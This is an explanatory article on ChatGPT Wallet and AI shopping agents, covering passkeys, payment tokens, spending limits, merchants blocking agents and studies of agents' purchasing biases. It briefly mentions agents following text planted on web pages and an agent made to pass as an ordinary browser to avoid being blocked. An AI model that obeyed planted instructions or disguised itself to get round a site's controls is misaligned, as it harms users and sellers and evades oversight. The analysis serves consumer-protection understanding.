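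Visa ties each passkey to one card on one device, so someone who uses two cards on both a phone and a laptop could need to register four times. Before a payment, the company running the checkout sends Visa details of the device, the seller and the total, and Visa replies with one of three results.

| Is there a passkey for this card on this device? | Issuer's response to the device | What the user does |
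|---|---|---|
| Yes | None needed for this step | Unlocks the passkey |
| No | Approves it | Creates a passkey |
| No | Challenges it | Proves their identity to the issuer, then creates a passkey |

The extra proof in the last row is a step-up check, in which the issuer can send a one-time code by text message, email or online banking. Visa's sample response also includes confirmation in the bank's app and a phone call to or from the bank. The guide does not give the issuers' reasons for challenging a device, but the check makes it harder for a thief with a stolen card number to register the card on their own phone.

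An emailed code would be a weaker check if the agent could read the user's inbox, but the agent would still need the user's device to create the passkey.

Once the passkey is set up, the user can approve later purchases on that device without another code. Visa says this avoids repeated calls to the issuer. The issuer still authorizes each charge, but it no longer has to confirm the user's identity.

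The guide describes two ways to request payment credentials. One request goes with a purchase instruction and can work while the user is asleep. The other is part of the passkey service and requires data from the passkey, along with the seller's name, its web address and the total. A company that wanted a person to approve every purchase could build on this second request.

### Whether the token works only for the approved purchase

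Suppose the user approves $141.60 for headphones, including tax and shipping. The agent then receives a token that works like a card number. If the network has tied the token to that amount and that shop, a $300 charge or a charge from another shop will fail. If it hasn't, the agent might be able to use the token to pay for something the user didn't approve.

The launch coverage does not say whether the network ties the token to the approved amount and seller. Visa wrote in June that its tokens for OpenAI would be "bound to specific agents and use cases", but a use case could mean one order or online shopping in general. The token's expiration date doesn't show that it is limited to one order either, because an ordinary checkout form asks for an expiration date on every card. Visa's comparison of the seller's charge with the agent's request would protect the user, but it is not clear that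 the wallet uses it.

The answer also affects how far the user can rely on the review screen. If an agent misreads a price of $219 as $129 and the screen repeats the mistake, the user will approve the wrong total. A token capped at $141.60 would block the larger charge, but with an unrestricted token the user would find out from their card statement. The wallet may avoid this problem by taking the total directly from the shop, though the launch coverage doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

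### The stricter token in Instant Checkout

OpenAI has already used a design that answers these questions. In Instant Checkout, the payment token carried a maximum amount, a named seller and an expiry time. The rules for it are in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification, which calls the set of restrictions an "allowance". Every field is required. For the headphones, the allowance might look like this:

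| Field | What it restricts | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | How many times the seller may use the token | One time, the only option so far |
| Maximum amount | The largest charge, in cents | 14160 |
| Currency | The currency of the charge | US dollars |
| Merchant | The seller that may use the token | The headphone shop's identifier |
| Checkout session | The order that the payment is for | This order's identifier |
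| Expiry | The time at which the permission ends | Half an hour after approval |

Visa's purchase instruction doesn't have to name a seller. An agent files the instruction before finding a product, when it may not know which shop it will use. Instant Checkout created its allowance after the customer had chosen a product, so the allowance could be much narrower.

The customer's last step was to click "Buy", after which the checkout session was completed, according to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*. OpenAI then sent the card details and the allowance to the seller's payment provider. The provider returned a token, OpenAI passed it to the seller, and the seller used it to charge the customer. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the token as single-use and leaves refunds and chargebacks to the seller and its provider.

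The payment provider could enforce the allowance without relying on the agent. Worldpay, a payment processor, tells sellers that it checks the allowances OpenAI specified before it processes a payment. A seller's attempt to charge $161.60 for the headphones should therefore fail, even if the agent had not flagged it.

Instant Checkout also took the figures on the customer's screen from a more reliable source. The seller's system held the order and sent ChatGPT the options, messages and errors to display, so the agent did not have to read the total off a web page.

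This precision required the seller to supply an order identifier and use a payment provider that supported the allowance. ChatGPT Wallet avoids that work by giving the agent a number to enter in an ordinary card form, which is a large part of its appeal to sellers. An ordinary shop has no allowance to check, so the card network would have to store the approved amount and seller and compare them with the charge during authorization. This is feasible in principle but depends on the network identifying the shop behind the charge.

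OpenAI still offers the older approach, checkout inside ChatGPT, as a beta to selected marketplace partners. It recommends that most other developers send customers to the seller's own checkout.

### The objection that approval defeats the purpose

People use agents to avoid doing things themselves, so requiring their approval can seem to make an agent pointless. Futurism made this objection to ChatGPT Agent, a later OpenAI product that also needed a person present for some tasks. It called the requirement "unequivocally a good thing" for safety but complained that the agent was "both too dumb and too powerful to just let loose".

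OpenAI replies that the wallet is at a first stage. It wrote in its launch post that it was starting with limited availability "so we can learn", and full delegation remains its aim. Luke Gebb of American Express likewise called the launch an "early phase". OpenAI therefore accepts much of the objection and defends approval for every purchase only as the right rule for now.

The time needed to approve every purchase depends on how many purchases the agent makes. If each approval takes 15 seconds, a household that buys 20 things a month through an agent would spend five minutes approving them, which is little compared with the time the agent saves by searching and filling in forms. The approval time is therefore a weak objection to the rule for household purchases such as headphones. It is close to decisive for a coding agent that makes 200 small purchases of computing power overnight, because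 someone would have to be awake to spend 50 minutes approving them.

A first stage could also produce evidence for moving to a second. OpenAI could learn from rejected carts when the agent chose badly or misunderstood the request. If users almost never rejected repeat orders of pet food, that would be some reason to stop asking for approval of them, though a weaker one if users were approving without looking. The launch coverage gives no error rate, rejection rate or other measure that OpenAI would use to decide that agents are ready, so users cannot tell how long the first stage will last.

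### Approval thresholds as a middle course

An approval threshold lets the agent make small purchases without asking but requires it to ask about larger ones. If a user set an approval threshold of $50 and a decline threshold of $150, the agent could make purchases of up to $50 on its own, would need approval for those between $50 and $150, and could not make any above $150.

The table compares this arrangement with approval for every purchase and with a limit alone, assuming that each control works as intended.

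| Purchase | Approval every time | Ask above $50, refuse above $150 | Refuse above $150, never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 of computing power at 2 a.m. | Waits until the user wakes up | Goes through | Goes through |
| $31 eggs when the user wanted only a price | User can reject them | Goes through | Goes through |
| $141.60 for the wrong headphones | User can reject them | User can reject them | Goes through |
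| $200 for headphones | User can reject them | Refused | Refused |

The threshold removes the least useful interruptions and adds a firm cap that the wallet does not yet have. But price is a poor guide to whether the agent has understood the request. A $25 threshold would have required approval for Fowler's eggs, but a $50 threshold would not. A user could reduce this risk by also requiring approval for a first purchase from any shop, or for any purchase that follows a request only to search. The second rule would be hard to enforce outside the agent, because the agent interprets the request.

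Small purchases can also add up. An agent could split a $135 order into three purchases of $45 and never reach the $50 threshold. Contactless cards have a similar problem, so many issuers ask for a PIN after several taps in a row. An agent's threshold would need a similar count of recent purchases or a running total of spending.

An advantage of an approval threshold is that users can adjust it gradually. At $0, it matches the wallet's present rule, and the agent has to ask about every purchase. If the approval and decline thresholds are both $150, the agent never asks, and purchases above that amount are declined. OpenAI could start users at $0 and let them raise the threshold as they gain confidence, which would suit Forestell's expectation that people will tire of approving routine purchases. OpenAI has not specifically promised to add an approval threshold.

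Visa promised approval thresholds in June, but its developer guide has no field for them. If the agent's own software checks whether a purchase exceeds $50, the user is again relying on the agent to ask for approval, although a number leaves less room for misjudgment than Operator's "significant action" standard. The threshold would be stronger if the network withheld the token for any purchase above $50 until the user passed a passkey check.

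## The case for letting sellers and banks decide

Amazon, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab keep outside agents away from some or all of their services, even when the user has given full permission. They argue that they should decide which agents to deal with, because an agent's mistakes can harm them and their customers. They therefore reject the assumption behind spending limits and approval screens, which is that an agent may buy whatever its user has properly permitted.

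A shop that ships the $129 headphones can lose both the goods and the money if the customer disputes the charge. A bank that gives an agent access to an account has to deal with the consequences if the agent sends money to the wrong place. The shop and the bank had no part in the user's decision to trust the agent, and they can't see the instructions the user gave it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

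The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity then declined to add a label to the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

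Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized computer access, and a similar California law. Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws in its appeal brief, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whether a user's permission was enough to let Comet into an Amazon account. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her as finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to destroy its copies of Amazon's data and to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case continued.

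The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold and then vacated it on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the computer fraud law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. It also found that the public interest favored Perplexity because an injunction would restrict the development of a new technology, according to Retail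 Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*.

The ruling still leaves Amazon with a lot of power. The court ruled only on the evidence it had and did not settle whether Perplexity could be liable on other legal grounds. The ruling might also not protect every agent. An always-on agent, such as one of OpenAI's dots, may work from its maker's servers while the user's computer is off, which would make it harder to argue that the user is accessing the shop.

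The court did not order Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon can still program its website to turn them away. In October, two months after the ruling, GeekWire reported that Amazon had moved almost immediately to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, as Steele noted.

### United's ban and the banks' blocks

United announced its policy on 11 November, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet. In United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), the company gives three reasons:

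- Customers who share their login with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information.
- The assistant may buy tickets, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles when the customer did not intend it.
- Automated actions could break federal aviation rules. At check-in, for instance, a human has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

The restriction covers United's own website and app as well as bookings through travel agencies and aggregators.

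These reasons justify a narrower policy than the one United adopted. The baggage rule is a good reason to stop agents from checking passengers in, but not from booking seats. Sharing a password is dangerous, but an agent doesn't need one to buy a ticket as a guest, and with ChatGPT Wallet it doesn't need the real card number either. The wallet's approval screen also lets the customer stop an unintended purchase. Schlappig (2026) also warned in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* that the broad wording could affect tools that search for flights bookable with miles. United bans only "unauthorized" agents, so it could authorize some later.

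The banks have a stronger case, because an agent inside a financial account can do much more damage. Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as its clients, as Cohen (2026) reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, argues that once a client gives a chatbot their password, neither the client nor Schwab can fully control what it does. Wurster said Schwab blocks dozens of attempts a week, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026). JPMorgan's head, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents into its systems because they could threaten customers. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) describes major US banks detecting and removing agents that were already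 taking actions in accounts.

An agent with a brokerage password could reach a client's life savings, which is a more serious risk than buying the wrong headphones, since those can usually be returned. Schwab is also preparing a safer alternative. InternetUA reports that outside AI models will be able to connect through a channel that Schwab controls, where they can view balances and help with research but not transfer money. Schwab's systems will enforce that restriction, much as Visa wants its network to enforce a spending limit.

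These blocks apply to logins and transfers, not card purchases. When a customer pays with a Chase card through ChatGPT Wallet, the agent receives a token and never signs in to the bank. As the issuer, JPMorgan could decline such a charge, but Dimon's reported remarks don't suggest that it will.

For card purchases, some banks have asked for conditions instead of a ban. In September, a group that included NatWest, Bank of America, ING and Capital One warned that AI shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reported their concern that the technology could outpace consumer protections. The risks they listed, according to 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026), include agents that ask for card details and type them into shopping sites, which ChatGPT Wallet's tokens are meant to prevent,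 and agents that steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection. The banks propose that companies disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, and that consumers and merchants remain free to choose which AI shopping services they use.

### How a seller recognizes an agent

A website can try to identify an agent from its IP address and its user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot names itself. Cloudflare, whose servers stand between websites and their visitors and can filter traffic, explains in *Securing agentic commerce* that both are easy to fake. For Instant Checkout, OpenAI asked sellers to allow requests from its published IP addresses, according to its *Agentic commerce in production*.

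Cloudflare has proposed a more reliable method, Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs its requests cryptographically. Visa announced a system in October 2025 that builds on this method, the Trusted Agent Protocol, and American Express uses Web Bot Auth in its own program, according to Digital Transactions. With Visa's protocol, an agent looking for headphones would identify itself to a shop like this:

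1. **Registration.** The company that runs the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It joins the protocol and registers with the Visa Agent Registry Service, as Visa requires of companies that connect directly to Visa Intelligent Commerce.
2. **Signed request.** The agent asks the shop's server for the headphones page. It signs selected parts of the request with the private key and attaches the signature.
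3. **Lookup.** The shop, or a content delivery network acting for it, finds the agent's public key in the registry.
4. **Check.** The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the public key to test the signature. The test fails if anyone has altered a signed part, or if the sender used a different private key.
5. **Decision.** The shop admits the agent, restricts what it can do or turns it away.

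Besides identifying itself, an agent can use a signed request to state that it intends to buy, show whether the customer has an account with the shop and include payment information, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol*. These details matter to retailers who would otherwise know little about the person behind the agent.

Rubail Birwadker of Visa called the protocol "no-code functionality" in VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, though merchants may have to connect to Visa's developer service, according to the article. A shop may have little to do if its content delivery network already checks signatures, but one that runs its own servers has to build the check, for which Visa provides sample code.

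### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the registered agent's private key signed the request, and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* goes further and describes the request as coming from "a trustworthy source". Whether the source is trustworthy depends on how carefully Visa vets the companies in its registry and how quickly it removes one that misbehaves, neither of which the signature shows.

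As with Visa's own signature check at payment, a valid signature does not show that the customer wanted the headphones. An agent that misread the request or followed text planted on a web page will still produce valid signatures. The agent's signature also does not prove that its user owns the card. The passkey check and the issuer's checks have to establish that. The seller mainly learns which company is responsible for the agent, which is useful when something goes wrong.

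Identification also makes agents easier to exclude, since a shop that can recognize ChatGPT's agents can block them all. This helps explain why Perplexity didn't want its assistant to carry a label. An agent that passes for an ordinary browser may get into more shops than one that identifies itself, and the August ruling has lowered the legal risk of passing for a browser. Agent companies therefore have little reason to sign requests unless enough sellers treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

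It is unclear whether OpenAI has registered ChatGPT's agents with Visa for the wallet. OpenAI asks websites to recognize Web Bot Auth signatures, which a shop can check with OpenAI's public key, without using Visa's registry.

### Why shops decline legitimate purchases

Online shops have spent years trying to stop automated checkouts, because criminals use bots to test stolen card numbers and resellers use them to buy up scarce goods. A shopping agent can look very similar to these bots, since it may fill in the checkout form within seconds, connect from a data center instead of a home, and pay with a card number the shop has never seen. Pogorelec observed that a retailer with defenses tuned against automated checkout now has to separate wanted bots from unwanted ones.

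A purchase that the user has approved can still fail at several points:

| When it fails | Who refuses it | Likely reason | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reaches the product | The shop's firewall or content delivery network | The visitor is automated | Checking for a Web Bot Auth signature |
| At checkout, or after the order | The shop's fraud-screening system | The order resembles fraud | Telling the system that an approved agent placed the order |
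| During authorization | The issuer | The charge is unusual for the cardholder | A token that identifies the payment as an agent's |

The user's approval may not help much at the first two points. OpenAI records that the customer used a fingerprint to approve buying the headphones, but the launch coverage does not indicate that the shop receives this record. To the shop, the order may look no safer than one from a bot with a stolen card.

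Declining an honest order can make financial sense. Suppose the shop pays $116 for the headphones and sells them for $129. It gains $13 from an honest order and loses $116 from a fraudulent one, before any dispute fees. Accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is below 13/129, or about 10%. If the shop puts the risk of an unidentified automated order at 15%, accepting would lose it about $6 on average, so it refuses, even though it expects 85 out of 100 such orders to be honest. If a signature and other evidence lower its estimate to 2%, it would gain about $10 on average and should accept.

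A shop with thin margins will be stricter. With a margin of only $5, the break-even point falls to about 4%.

### OpenAI's playbook for businesses

OpenAI expected these problems. Alongside the wallet, it published a Commerce Partner Playbook that advises businesses on letting agents onto their sites and accepting their payments. OpenAI asks businesses to set their firewall or content delivery network to recognize Web Bot Auth, and to work with their payment and risk providers on identifying agent purchases. As Constantin reported, the playbook also covers uploading product feeds and setting up business profiles in ChatGPT, so that agents can find accurate information about a shop's products.

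OpenAI is also working directly with payment companies such as Stripe, Adyen and Checkout.com, and with fraud-screening firms including Signifyd, Riskified, Forter and Sardine. This may matter more than the playbook, since each of these firms serves many sellers. If one of them learns to recognize the wallet's purchases, every shop that uses its system could benefit without changing much. The launch coverage gives no figures on how often sellers decline the wallet's purchases, so it is too early to tell whether this work is succeeding.

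In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that websites need to ensure that agents are not "inadvertently blocked". The playbook can help a shop that wants ChatGPT's customers but blocks agents by accident, though it doesn't change anything at Amazon or United, which block agents on purpose.

### The user's right to choose who shops

Perplexity's supporters argue that people should be free to choose the tools they shop with. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the American Civil Liberties Union and its Northern California branch filed a brief urging the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer fraud laws. The institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* summarizes the court's view that the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool. If so, asking an agent to buy headphones is much like asking a human assistant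 to order them, and Amazon would not normally expect to approve the assistant.

Large sellers also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Amazon sells advertising in its search results, and advertisers gain little when an agent ignores the ads and picks the cheapest suitable product. Airlines worry about losing control of pricing, paid extras, loyalty programs and their relationship with customers, according to Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing*. The article includes a warning that hotels gave up too much power to online travel agencies decades ago. Schwab is developing its own AI assistant, Charley, which would face less competition if outside agents could not do the same work.

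A company can benefit from a restriction and still have a good reason for it. One way to judge its motives is to see whether it admits agents that solve the problem it complains about. Schwab's planned connection would do this, at least for viewing accounts and research. United leaves room for authorized agents, but its announcement does not explain how an agent can become authorized, which makes its safety argument less convincing.

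The argument from the user's choice is a good answer to the claim that an agent is breaking into a shop's computers, but it does not establish that the shop has to serve the agent. A customer may send anyone they like to a store, but the store can usually decline the sale.

### Which shops the wallet can reach

Many sellers want agents as customers. Shopify has given browser agents tools to update a shopper's checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms it, as Southern (2026) reported in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*. Because Shopify requires this confirmation itself, agents that use these tools may still have to ask buyers for approval even if OpenAI later lets users replace its own approval step with standing limits.

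Jarboe (2026) reports in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* that orders from AI shopping on Shopify have risen fifteenfold, though tests by the firm QAwerk found that shops' checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents. At the British retailer John Lewis, AI agents' share of searches rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, 金融界 reported. The share is still small, but if it keeps growing, a shop that blocks agents will lose more sales. Smaller shops have the most to gain, because an agent may bring them customers who would never have visited their websites. Amazon already has those customers, so it has less reason to share them.

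ChatGPT Wallet can in principle pay any seller that takes the user's card, but sellers largely determine where it works. Some reports in June described a list of "approved merchants", but merchants now decide which agents to accept. If Amazon sells a pair of headphones for $119 and another shop sells them for $129, the agent may be able to buy only the $129 pair, regardless of the user's spending limit or which purchases they would approve. The user can still buy from Amazon directly and save $10 if the agent tells them about the cheaper offer.

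These refusals were not designed to protect users from bad shops, and they may make users more likely to buy from one, because a dishonest shop has every reason to let agents in even when well-known retailers can do without agents' business.

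## Does a spending limit contain the loss?

If an agent reaches a dishonest shop, or chooses badly at an honest one, a spending limit caps what the user can lose. The maximum loss depends on whether the limit applies to each purchase, to all the charges under one instruction, or to everything the agent buys in a month. Every credit card also has a credit line, the most the issuer will lend, which applies whether or not an agent makes the purchase.

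### Why a limit per purchase doesn't cap the month

Suppose an agent tries to make five purchases for a household in one month. The table compares a limit of $150 per purchase with a limit of $300 per month.

| Purchase | Amount | $150 per purchase | $300 per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | $120 | Passes | Passes; $120 spent so far |
| Printer | $140 | Passes | Passes; $260 so far |
| Coat | $90 | Passes | Refused; it would bring the total to $350 |
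| Office chair | $145 | Passes | Refused; it would bring the total to $405 |
| Phone case | $40 | Passes | Passes; $300 so far |
| **Total spent** | | **$535** | **$300** |

A limit per purchase doesn't cap an agent's total spending. With a $150 limit, ten purchases could cost $1,500 and a hundred could cost $15,000, so the limit wouldn't stop a confused agent that keeps placing orders of $150 or less. A $300 monthly limit caps the total for the month, however many orders the agent places.

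A $300 monthly limit would let the agent spend the whole amount on one pair of headphones, so a careful user would also want a limit on each purchase. Because the monthly limit resets at the start of each month, the agent could spend $600 in two days, with $300 on 31 January and another $300 on 1 February.

A limit per instruction caps the total charged under that instruction only if Visa counts all its charges together, which is unclear from Visa's guide. Even if Visa does, four open $150 instructions could allow $600 in charges, although the user would have authenticated each instruction.

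The credit line is the only firm cap that ChatGPT Wallet users have now, and it is too high to help much. A cardholder who owes $1,000 on a card with an $8,000 line could lose $7,000 before the issuer refused a charge for lack of credit. Paying the bill makes the credit available again, so a year's losses could exceed the line. A user who wants a lower cap could link a card with a small credit line, if the wallet accepts it.

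### The limits that Visa documents and OpenAI plans

Visa's guide for shopping agents lacks budgets for a set period, but Visa already offers them to companies through its B2B Payment Controls service. Visa lists dozens of rules that companies can apply to cards through the service. One sets a maximum for each purchase. Another limits both the amount and the number of authorizations per day, week or month, so a company could allow ten charges a month that total no more than $1,000. A third sets the same kinds of limits for particular types of merchant, such as airlines and hotels, over periods of up to a year.

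Visa therefore has the technology for a monthly cap, and the obstacle to offering one for agents is probably not technical. But the service is for business payments, and Visa has not announced it as part of the OpenAI deal. If an employee links a company card to ChatGPT, any monthly limit already on the card would presumably still apply, because the network matches the token to the same card.

| Limit | What Visa documents | What OpenAI plans for the wallet |
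|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | Yes, for business cards | "Spending limits", without details |
| Per instruction | Yes, for agents, but without saying whether it covers the total | Not mentioned |
| Per period | Yes, for business cards | "Time periods", without details |
| Credit line | The issuer sets it | Already applies |

Steele quotes OpenAI's phrase "time periods", which could mean either a recurring budget, such as $300 a month, or a date when the agent's permission to shop ends, such as the end of the month. An end date would not cap the total spent unless OpenAI combined it with a spending limit that counts all purchases.

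### Charges that repeat or change

A subscription's first charge can be within a spending limit even if its total cost later exceeds it. A $15-a-month streaming service is far below a $150 limit, but it costs $180 in a year. A free trial passes any limit because it charges nothing at first. After the first payment, the seller usually starts each new charge, so the agent is no longer involved and has no reason to ask the user for approval.

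For a recurring instruction, the possible loss depends on whether the decline threshold applies to the total or to each charge. The $10,000 placeholder instruction in Visa's guide repeats weekly for about 80 weeks. The user could lose $10,000 if the threshold covers the total, or about $800,000 if it covers each charge.

The approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet may not solve this, because a user can't tell from a $0 total for a trial that it will renew at $99. OpenAI would also need to show the renewal price and date.

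Some sellers also collect a different amount from the one they authorized. A hotel may add minibar charges, a restaurant may add a tip, and a grocer may add the difference in price when it replaces an item that has run out. If Visa checks a $150 limit only at authorization, a grocer could authorize $140 and then collect $153. When an agent requests credentials, Visa accepts an optional settlement amount alongside the total, but does not explain whether it compares that amount with the limit.

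Visa offers one rule for business cards that accepts only charges within a range, such as $600 to $800, and another that accepts only an exact amount. An exact match suits headphones, whose price shouldn't change after checkout, but it would block many legitimate hotel and grocery bills. A range is more practical for those, as long as the user understands that the top of the range is the real limit.

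The agent may be unable to find out the total in advance. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a test of how ready sellers are for agents, discusses a US federal rule that has required sellers to show total prices for event tickets and short-term lodging since May 2025. The rule allows sellers to leave out government charges and shipping until just before the customer agrees to pay. A seller can therefore comply by stating that it adds tax at checkout, but an agent still cannot tell whether the purchase fits its budget.

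An agent could handle late fees better than a person. The same paper cites field experiments in which people bought more, and chose more expensive options, when sellers revealed fees late. A developer can instruct an agent to stop if it can't determine the total, and the effort already spent on the order wouldn't tempt the agent to complete it.

### An affordable purchase can still be a bad one

A spending limit caps the price an agent can pay, but the agent can still choose badly within that limit. If identical pairs of headphones cost $70 and $140, a $150 limit allows either purchase, and a user whose agent buys the more expensive pair loses $70 even though no control failed.

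*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how often agents make choices like this, using ACES, a mock online shop where researchers could change one feature at a time. They moved products around the page at random, varied prices and ratings, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 choices. Because the changes were random, their effects on the choices could not be explained by better products having better positions.

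All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would. But they also responded strongly to features that don't make a product any better:

- **Position.** For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first was worth about as much as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller could raise the price by only about 17% after the same move without losing sales.
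- **Endorsement.** A product that Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose 10% of the time rose to 42.6% with an "Overall Pick" label. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were 24.3% and 19.9%.
- **Description.** The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of the tests the rewrite made no clear difference, but in one it raised a phone cover's market share by 23.6 percentage points.

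An endorsement can contain information about quality, so following one isn't always a mistake. Favoring a product for its position is harder to justify, because the researchers assigned positions at random. For the two models most affected by position, a $140 pair in the first row would be about as attractive as an identical $70 pair in the second.

The researchers then told the agents to ignore position, which made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritize price made the agents much more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, though some position bias remained. A user who asks for "the cheapest pair with good reviews" may therefore save more than one who lowers the spending limit from $150 to $140.

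### When agents deal with sellers' agents

In ACES, an agent chose from a page. Microsoft researchers tested a harder task in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), where the agent also had to talk to sellers. They simulated a market in which customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid, while other AI agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

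The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. They set the value at twice the average price of the items if the order included everything the customer had asked for. If anything was missing, the value was zero and the customer lost the price.

For example, a meal that costs $20 on average is worth $40 to the customer. An agent that buys it for $18 scores $22. An agent that pays $16 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted scores minus $16, although it spent less. A $25 spending limit would allow both orders.

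When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced total customer benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this test, so the drop would probably be smaller for users who run it with more reasoning.

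All the models also strongly favored the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A business could exploit this by replying quickly with a high price that was still below the spending limit.

Bansal and colleagues examined seven runs of Qwen3-14b, a small open model that performed badly, and found that it purchased excessively and had no criteria for choosing. A monthly limit would have stopped the excessive purchasing, but a limit per purchase would have done little to contain it.

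### Have newer agents improved?

Both experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and agents have since become much more capable. Results from the 2026 studies are more favorable but mixed.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested a panel of models on lists of five hotels. On average, the models recommended a hotel only 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth than when it was listed first. Position had almost no effect on most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended a hotel about 26 points more often when it was listed first. The average effect is much smaller than the ACES results suggest, but a short list of hotels is also easier to compare than a page of products.

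*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that a product's position affected agents' choices mainly when the models were reasoning with low effort. Some models tended to neglect products in the middle, and higher effort reduced this in all of them. The quality of a purchase may therefore depend on a setting the user never sees. A company that lowers the effort to save money on routine orders would make those purchases worse without breaching any limit.

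Sellers' claims can still lead an agent to overpay within a spending limit. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more an agent would pay for one of two otherwise identical products when the seller added a persuasive cue. With no cue, GPT-4o chose headphones that cost 10% more only about 1% of the time. It would pay 19.8% more for a product with a claim of authority, and 1.6% more for one with a scarcity message. GPT-4o would therefore be equally likely to choose a $120 pair with no authority claim or a $144 pair with one, and a $150 limit would allow either. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are better evidence of how the loss arises than of its size today.

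A user might not have chosen better than the agent. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared humans with AI agents choosing from randomly ordered lists and found stronger position bias in the humans, though the experiment studied the influence of popularity rather than shopping.

For spending limits, the amount lost matters more than the number of mistakes. An agent that overpays by $2 on five of ten purchases costs its user $10, while one that makes a single $60 mistake looks more accurate but costs six times as much. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) applies this distinction in a simulated market with two sellers. It presents the same costs through different fee arrangements and measures the buyer's benefit and the sellers' earnings. Those measures are closer to what a user needs to know than a count of correct choices.

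### Does revealing the budget raise the price?

A spending limit indicates how much a user is willing to spend, and a seller that learns it could raise the price. If a shop would normally quote $129 for headphones but learns that the customer will pay up to $150, it could quote $149, and the limit would not block the extra $20.

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how much sellers could learn about what a customer would pay. An AI buyer discussed wireless headphones with an AI seller for up to four turns. The study assigned each buyer one of six price levels, from $50 to $500. Some buyers received that level as an exact budget, with strict orders to keep it secret. Others received only a description of a customer at that level, such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. Another AI model then read each of the 720 conversations and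 estimated the most the customer would pay.

The secret budgets stayed fairly well hidden. When the true budget rose by $100, the estimate rose by only $21 on average. When buyers had a description of the customer instead of a budget figure, the estimate rose by the full $100, because the features they asked about and the price differences they raised concerns about revealed the price level. The estimate still rose by $93 when the researchers removed the customer's occupation, lifestyle and other personal details from the conversations.

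Even with the descriptions, the estimates were off by $48 on average, which is a lot for a $129 purchase. Alavi and Nozari measured what a seller could infer, not what the customer paid, so the experiment does not establish that agents with known budgets pay more. Their paper cites research in which personalized pricing raised sellers' profits substantially, with mixed effects on customers, and a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which AI agents that negotiated with each other sometimes overspent. Together, these findings make a higher price plausible where sellers quote to each customer individually.

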